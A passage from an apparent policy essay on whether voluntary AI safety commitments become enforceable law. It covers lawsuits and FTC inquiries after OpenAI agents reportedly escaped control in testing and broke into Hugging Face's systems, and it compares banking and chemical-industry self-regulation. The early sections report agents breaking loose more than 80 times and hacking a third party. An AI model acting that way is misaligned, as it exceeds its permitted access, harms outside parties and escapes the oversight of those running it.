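California Attorney General Bonta also accuses OpenAI of hiding the scale of the problem. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

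OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the incident, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with Bonta's office.

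Other developers, including Anthropic, reported similar incidents. But the tug owners in the *T.J. Hooper* case could also say that their rivals were no more careful, and the court still held them liable. The comparison doesn't answer the deception claim either, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own tests.

The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the state has sued two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which is trivial for OpenAI. But courts can count every misleading statement separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation. The other remedies could cost OpenAI more. A judge could make it give up profits or order it to change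 how it runs its tests, and violating that order would be contempt of court.

General law may also fit the break-in better than SB 53. One of SB 53's incident categories covers loss of control that causes death or injury, but no account of the break-in mentions either. The Unfair Competition Law doesn't require death or injury.

#### The nonprofits' suits

LASST sued OpenAI on the day six companies signed the White House accord. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission, or caused its agents to. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST also cites a California statute, in force since January, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". This claim doesn't depend on any voluntary commitment or safety framework.

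OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". LASST may have difficulty relying on the new statute because it applies to harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents attacked Hugging Face rather than LASST. Duball describes the case as a class action, but *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes a suit by LASST itself.

In November LASST and its partner law firm, Gerstein Harrow, helped four other nonprofits bring a much broader case. The plaintiffs want a judge to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The practices they call unlawful include letting AI systems improve themselves and developing artificial general intelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No company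 had filed a response by 13 November.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on general law and on the companies' warnings rather than their promises. It quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI will go "really, really badly" and cites similar remarks by Sam Altman and Elon Musk. These warnings may show that executives foresaw the danger, but showing that building such systems is already illegal is much harder. California's narrower case over particular tests and statements seems more likely to succeed.

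### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The FTC began its inquiry in the summer and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

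A subpoena is a demand for information, not an accusation that a company broke the law. The agency is using its general power over unfair and deceptive practices and has not publicly tied the inquiry to a particular voluntary commitment. But the documents it requested on both incidents and safeguards would let it compare what the companies claimed with what they did.

The privacy group EPIC had asked the FTC to use this power against OpenAI two years earlier. Its complaint, *In re OpenAI* (2024), urged the agency to investigate alleged unfair and deceptive practices and to require continuous risk monitoring. The complaint cites both the federal statute and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles with no legal force. Soft law can thus enter a legal dispute as a description of what a responsible company would do.

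If the FTC found that a developer had deceived people about its AI testing, it could issue an order requiring practices that the developer had previously only promised. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can fine one for violating an order, which typically lasts 20 years. Facebook agreed to such an order after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

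### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that it was unclear which laws might apply to harm from its chatbots, according to the Reuters report that Duball cites. It added that its models' autonomous abilities could increase the harm from errors, misalignment or security flaws, because they "may result in real-world consequences".

An amended version from 10 November went further. According to the four nonprofits, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause so much harm that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover it. Anthropic could not pay for all of it either, which makes lawsuits a weaker deterrent.

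These warnings inform investors and also protect Anthropic, because shareholders can't easily claim that it concealed a risk it described. Anthropic had also published accounts of its own hacking-test incidents before it sold the shares. But the warnings helped Anthropic's opponents too, who quoted the one about insurance in court papers two days after the amended prospectus appeared.

### Does liability make promises stronger or vaguer?

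A company can protect itself from a deception suit by keeping its promise or by promising less. Some invented numbers illustrate the choice. Suppose a developer gets $10 million of business if it promises that "a person watches every hacking test", and $6 million if it promises only that it uses "appropriate oversight". It loses $100 million if a court finds that it misled customers.

| Choice | Business gained | Cost of monitoring | Chance of losing in court | Expected result |
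|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the precise promise and keep it | $10 million | $5 million | 2% | $3 million gain |
| Make the precise promise and ignore it | $10 million | None | 20% | $10 million loss |
| Make the vague promise | $6 million | None | 2% | $4 million gain |

The lawsuit risk stops the company from making the precise promise and ignoring it, but the vague promise is still the most profitable. If the vague promise brought in only $2 million because customers distrusted it, the company would profit most by making the precise promise and keeping it. Deception law therefore works better when buyers ask for specific commitments.

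There is little evidence that concern about liability has changed the wording of companies' commitments. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required, and thereby violating SB 53. OpenAI rejected this reading of the framework, but told Fortune that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had sought to clarify it. The dispute shows how unclear wording can help a company defend itself, but not that OpenAI wrote the framework with lawsuits in mind. In the same month, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, but it did not give liability as a reason.

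Negligence law gives companies less reason to make vague promises, because a court can consider whether their testing was reasonable whatever they promised. Vagueness also offers little protection against a nuisance claim or a computer-crime statute. However, all these cases can discourage candour. A developer that reports every escaped agent gives plaintiffs more evidence, and an executive who warns of disaster may later have the warning quoted in court. But California's complaint about the undisclosed incidents makes silence risky too.

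A binding agreement avoids some of these problems because the company can't reword it alone. OpenAI accepted one in 2025, when Bonta cleared its corporate restructuring. The agreement included security commitments and an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. The state could probably enforce the agreement without proving that anyone had relied on a public promise. Bonta had leverage because OpenAI needed clearance to restructure, and few other developers need comparable approval from a state.

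## What the cases share, compared with banking and chemicals

Most AI commitments have less force behind them than OpenAI's agreement with California. The table shows the results of the four-part test for the nine cases as they stood in early December 2026.

| Commitment | Act expected | Who checks | Cost of failing | Opting out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reports | Publish a report with each major model | Anyone who looks for it | Criticism, and a fine in California | Hard for large developers in California |
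| Safety frameworks | Publish a framework and follow it | State officials, and auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Up to $1 million per violation in California | Hard for large developers in states with a law |
| Promise to halt | Stop if safeguards fall short | Mostly the company | Criticism | Easy, by rewriting the promise |
| European code | Set risk tiers, test models and report the results | The AI Office | Closer supervision, and large fines for breaching the AI Act | Easy to leave the code, hard to escape the Act |
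| Biological and cyber tests | Test before release, by a method the company chooses | The company and testers it hires | Awkward questions | Fairly easy |
| AI institutes' joint guidance | Follow set steps, such as keeping full logs | Nobody | None | Easy |
| US testing before release | Give the government early access, on unpublished terms | Federal officials | Possibly a blocked model | Risky for developers of closed models |
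| White House accord | Hire an auditor by 31 December | A White House task force | Political embarrassment | Easy, as Microsoft and Amazon showed |
| Duties under general law | Take reasonable care and don't mislead customers | Courts and consumer agencies | Penalties, damages and court orders | Impossible, though a company can promise less |

Companies have the most precise instructions for steps that cost little, such as publishing a document or hiring an auditor by a certain date. The most severe consequences, such as a blocked model or a court order, come from officials and judges who haven't told companies in advance exactly what would satisfy them. Europe comes closest to combining detailed requirements with a heavy penalty, though enforcement there has only just begun.

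One reason for this split is that a legislator can define "publish a framework" in a sentence, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe enough to release. People who check compliance therefore tend to review paperwork. Companies find it hard to opt out of a commitment only where a government or court has power over them whether or not they signed up. Rivals, customers and insurers have made some commitments more attractive, but a large developer can still refuse a commitment backed only by their pressure.

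Nine recent cases can't show that these features cause companies to comply. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* compares six arrangements for governing AI and has the same problem. In its sample, voluntary commitments cover some of the most capable systems and also have the weakest institutions, so either could be the reason oversight fails. Banking and chemicals offer a better test because researchers have had decades to measure what voluntary rules did there.

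### Bank capital: a non-binding accord with supervisors behind it

A bank's capital is mainly its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. During the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s, supervisors worried that the largest international banks had too little of it. The Basel Committee, which brought together central banks and supervisors from twelve countries, agreed on a common minimum in July 1988. The committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) stated what supervisors intended to do. It set no penalty and left each country to decide how to apply it.

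The accord's main rule was a ratio:

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8 percent.

Each type of asset had one of five weights, from 0 percent for cash to 100 percent for an ordinary business loan. Suppose a bank has $100 million in cash, $100 million in home loans (weighted at 50 percent) and $100 million in business loans. Its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 50 + 100 = $150 million. Under the 8 percent minimum, it needs at least $12 million of capital, at least half of it core capital (shareholders' equity and disclosed reserves). Banks had to hold capital equal to at least 7.25 percent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1990 and 8 percent by the end of 1992.

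#### Why other countries adopted it

The Committee sent the accord to supervisors around the world and encouraged them to apply it to banks with significant international business. By the late 1990s over 100 countries had done so. Quillin notes that this happened even though the accord had no enforcement mechanism and nobody had campaigned systematically for it.

Chey (2007), in *Do markets enhance convergence on international standards?*, found that regulators in South Korea and Taiwan adopted the accord mainly because they feared that foreign markets would close to banks that did not comply. *Compliance with International Soft Law*, a study of 107 countries, found that market forces only partly explain why countries implemented the accord. Democracies were consistently more likely to do so, perhaps because their governments find it harder to ignore a rule they have publicly accepted.

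#### What happened to banks below the minimum

Once a national supervisor adopted the ratio, its banks could no longer treat it as optional. In the United States, for example, a 1991 law requires a bank that falls below the minimum to submit a plan for rebuilding its capital, and restricts its growth in the meantime. British and American supervisors also set higher ratios for individual banks. Investors could add pressure too, because a common ratio made weak banks easier to spot.

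Jackson, Furfine and colleagues (1999) report in *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* that the average capital ratio of major banks in the Committee's main member countries rose from 9.3 percent in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996. They reviewed more than 130 papers for the Committee and found it hard to separate the effects of supervisors from those of investors. But several studies suggested that firmly applied standards made weak banks rebuild their capital faster.

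Some banks met the ratio by lending less, which may have hurt small companies and the property sector in the United States. Blum and Hellwig (1995) discuss the hypothesis that the rush to meet the 1992 deadline helped cause a credit shortage there. A rule that changes behaviour can therefore harm people who never agreed to it.

#### How banks learned to game the ratio

Loans to very safe companies and to struggling ones both had a weight of 100 percent, so each $100 million lent required $8 million of capital. A bank could repackage a safe loan and sell it to investors, lend the money to a riskier borrower and report the same capital ratio. By March 1998 the ten largest US bank holding companies had about $200 billion of repackaged loans outstanding, not counting mortgages. Jackson and colleagues cautioned that banks also had other reasons to sell loans, but concluded that for some banks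 the ratio was starting to lose its meaning.

Governments sometimes let banks satisfy the letter of the accord while defeating its purpose. In *Compliance with international regulatory regimes*, a study of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, Chey (2006) calls this "cosmetic compliance" and finds that Japan's compliance was cosmetic from 1988 to 2003. Market pressure helped produce formal compliance in all three countries, but real compliance also needed a capable national regulator.

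From the end of 1997, the Committee let banks use their own models to calculate the capital they needed against market losses. The Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee* says that many people lost faith in banks' reported capital ratios during the financial crisis of 2007–09, and that the Committee found "a worrying degree of variability" in how banks calculated risk. In 2017 the Committee limited how far a bank's own models could reduce its capital requirement.

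The accord passes the four-part test for a bank whose supervisor enforces it. The bank must meet a specific ratio, the supervisor checks it, the bank's business is restricted if it falls short, and the bank can't leave the accord without giving up banking in that country. But a bank could meet the ratio and still take too much risk.

### Chemicals: a programme without sanctions

The chemical industry's programme had much weaker backing. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to adopt it.

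The programme had more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

#### Did members pollute less?

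King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. US law required these facilities to report their toxic emissions, so the data did not depend on the programme. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level they expected for its size and line of business.

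The companies that joined the programme tended to be dirtier than their peers. Emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, but members improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter method, which controls for lasting differences between companies, showed no significant effect. Its estimate relied only on companies that joined or left during the period, so it is weak evidence that the programme did harm. Neither method showed that the programme helped.

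Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Companies choose whether to join, so a simple comparison might only show that dirtier companies sign up. To address this, they predicted membership from factors that should not directly affect a plant's pollution, such as the characteristics of the company's other plants. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of progress.

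#### Accidents were different

*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by the same researchers (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran), reports a more favourable result. It estimates that membership prevented about three serious accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 percent. Members had more accidents than non-members (1.59 against 1.12 per 100 plants a year). The 69 percent is measured against an estimate of how many accidents members would have had outside the programme, so it depends heavily on the statistical model. Another method put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

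They argue that accidents differ from pollution because accidents cost the company money in liability and insurance, and managers can prevent some of them just by being attentive. Cutting pollution often means rebuilding part of a plant, and the law didn't restrict some of the chemicals involved. This fits the earlier inequality, because a programme without sanctions can still work if complying is cheap and failure is already expensive.

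#### Outside certification changed little

From 2005 the association required members to hire accredited auditors to visit their headquarters and some of their facilities, with all audits to be completed by the end of 2007. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison of 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

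The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals, not whether it had reached a particular level of emissions. An early draft of the emissions study, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), found signs of improvement in 2009 and 2010, so the benefits may have taken time to appear. The White House accord could still have the same weakness, because its auditors will ask whether controls work "as intended", and an outside check does little if the company still decides what counts as success.

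### What carries over to AI

AI has no equivalent of banking's 8 percent capital ratio. A bank can work towards the same number for years, but a threshold in a dangerous-capability test would need constant revision as models outgrow the test. Each revision would give companies a chance to argue for a lower standard.

There are also too few frontier developers for the kind of study that tested Responsible Care. Suppose six developers have audits and six don't, and an unaudited developer has a 10 percent chance of a serious incident each year. If audits halve that chance, we would expect 1.5 incidents in the audited group over five years and 3 in the other. But there is about a 31 percent chance that the audited group would have at least as many incidents as the other. So even if audits halve the risk, regulators might not be able to tell after five years.

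Researchers also lack the kind of records for AI that they had for chemicals. Factories had to report their emissions every year, whether or not they belonged to the programme. Most information about AI incidents still comes from the companies, and the worst harms that safety frameworks address have never happened. Incident reports under state laws should help, but researchers may see only an anonymized summary.

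Market access encourages compliance in AI as it does in banking. South Korea and Taiwan adopted the Basel accord partly to protect their banks' foreign business, and an AI developer has a similar reason to satisfy the European Union. Self-measurement is also a problem in both industries, because a bank that calculates its own risk and a developer that tests its own model both gain from a favourable result.

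Self-regulation is also easier in a small industry. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear plant operators inspect one another. The institute had fewer companies to watch, and they faced less competition because the government regulated their business. It could also turn to a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI has few companies but intense competition, and its industry groups have no comparable regulator in the United States.

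At the G7 summit in June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an industry standards body led by the United States. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) supports the idea if governments and civil society take part and the rules are enforceable, and cites the Basel standards as a model. But the Basel Committee's members already had the power to supervise banks in their own countries. An AI standards body would have to agree on what to measure and also persuade governments to create much of that power.

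### Three rival explanations

Some commitments may only appear to have turned into regulation. Each of the following alternative explanations could fit some cases but not others.

#### Law would have come anyway

If this is right, governments would have passed similar laws at about the same time without any promises from companies. Responsible Care shows how hard this is to rule out. According to the 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues, laws covered 13 percent of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002. The programme may have shown legislators what was feasible, or they may have been responding to a decade of public anger about pollution.

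The timing in AI gives this explanation some support. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the first White House pledges. California's Scott Wiener announced a safety bill the same month Anthropic published the first framework. General rules on negligence and deception are much older.

The explanation accounts less well for what the laws require. SB 53 took much of its structure from the companies' frameworks. California might still have regulated frontier AI without them, but probably with a different kind of law. The explanation also cannot account for practices that spread without a law, such as rival developers using the same biology tests.

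#### Companies make promises to delay law

If this explanation is right, companies will promise more when legislation looks likely, weaken their promises when the threat fades, and oppose attempts to make those promises binding. The chemical industry fits the first prediction, since it launched Responsible Care partly because it expected stricter rules.

The evidence from AI is mixed. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when it saw little interest from the US government in safety rules, as the explanation predicts. But a company that sincerely wanted rules for everyone might also withdraw such a promise rather than keep it alone. The six companies signed the White House accord while more than 20 countries were calling for mandatory tests, although in signing it they also accepted that legislation might eventually make sense.

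The companies' support for state laws is harder to explain as an attempt to delay regulation. Anthropic backed SB 53, and both OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill, which included compulsory audits. They may have preferred a mild law to a stricter one, but then they would be trying to influence the law rather than postpone it. California's legislators also treated the companies' promises as a reason to act. The promises may have had the opposite effect in Congress, but the absence of a federal law doesn't show this, since Congress could have failed to act for many other reasons.

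#### Companies shape the rule that will judge them

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination without saying exactly how to comply. Many employers set up grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices, and the most visible organisations were among the most likely to do so. Employers thus helped to decide what counted as obeying the law, because judges over time came to treat such procedures as evidence of fair treatment, sometimes without checking whether they worked.

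Applied to AI, this predicts that legislators will write broad duties, companies will respond with documents and committees, and regulators will accept these as proof of safety. Much of the evidence fits. California enforces thresholds that the companies write, the European code defines "best practice" by what developers accept, and the accord's auditors will start from the companies' intentions. Mueller and Yoo admit that industry can capture private standards, but argue that an open process can reduce the danger and that critics should compare standards with real regulation, not ideal regulation.

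The explanation fits less well where outsiders added duties that most companies had not chosen. For example, the European code requires forecasts of future capabilities, and SB 53 protects whistleblowers. The AI Office can also run its own tests instead of accepting a company's account. Whether it does so regularly will be better evidence than the code's wording.

California's suit against OpenAI could also test whether a court will accept the company's safety framework and public assurances as proof that it behaved responsibly, as Edelman observed courts doing in discrimination cases. If the court instead examines whether OpenAI's controls could have contained the agents, other developers will have reason to test their own controls.
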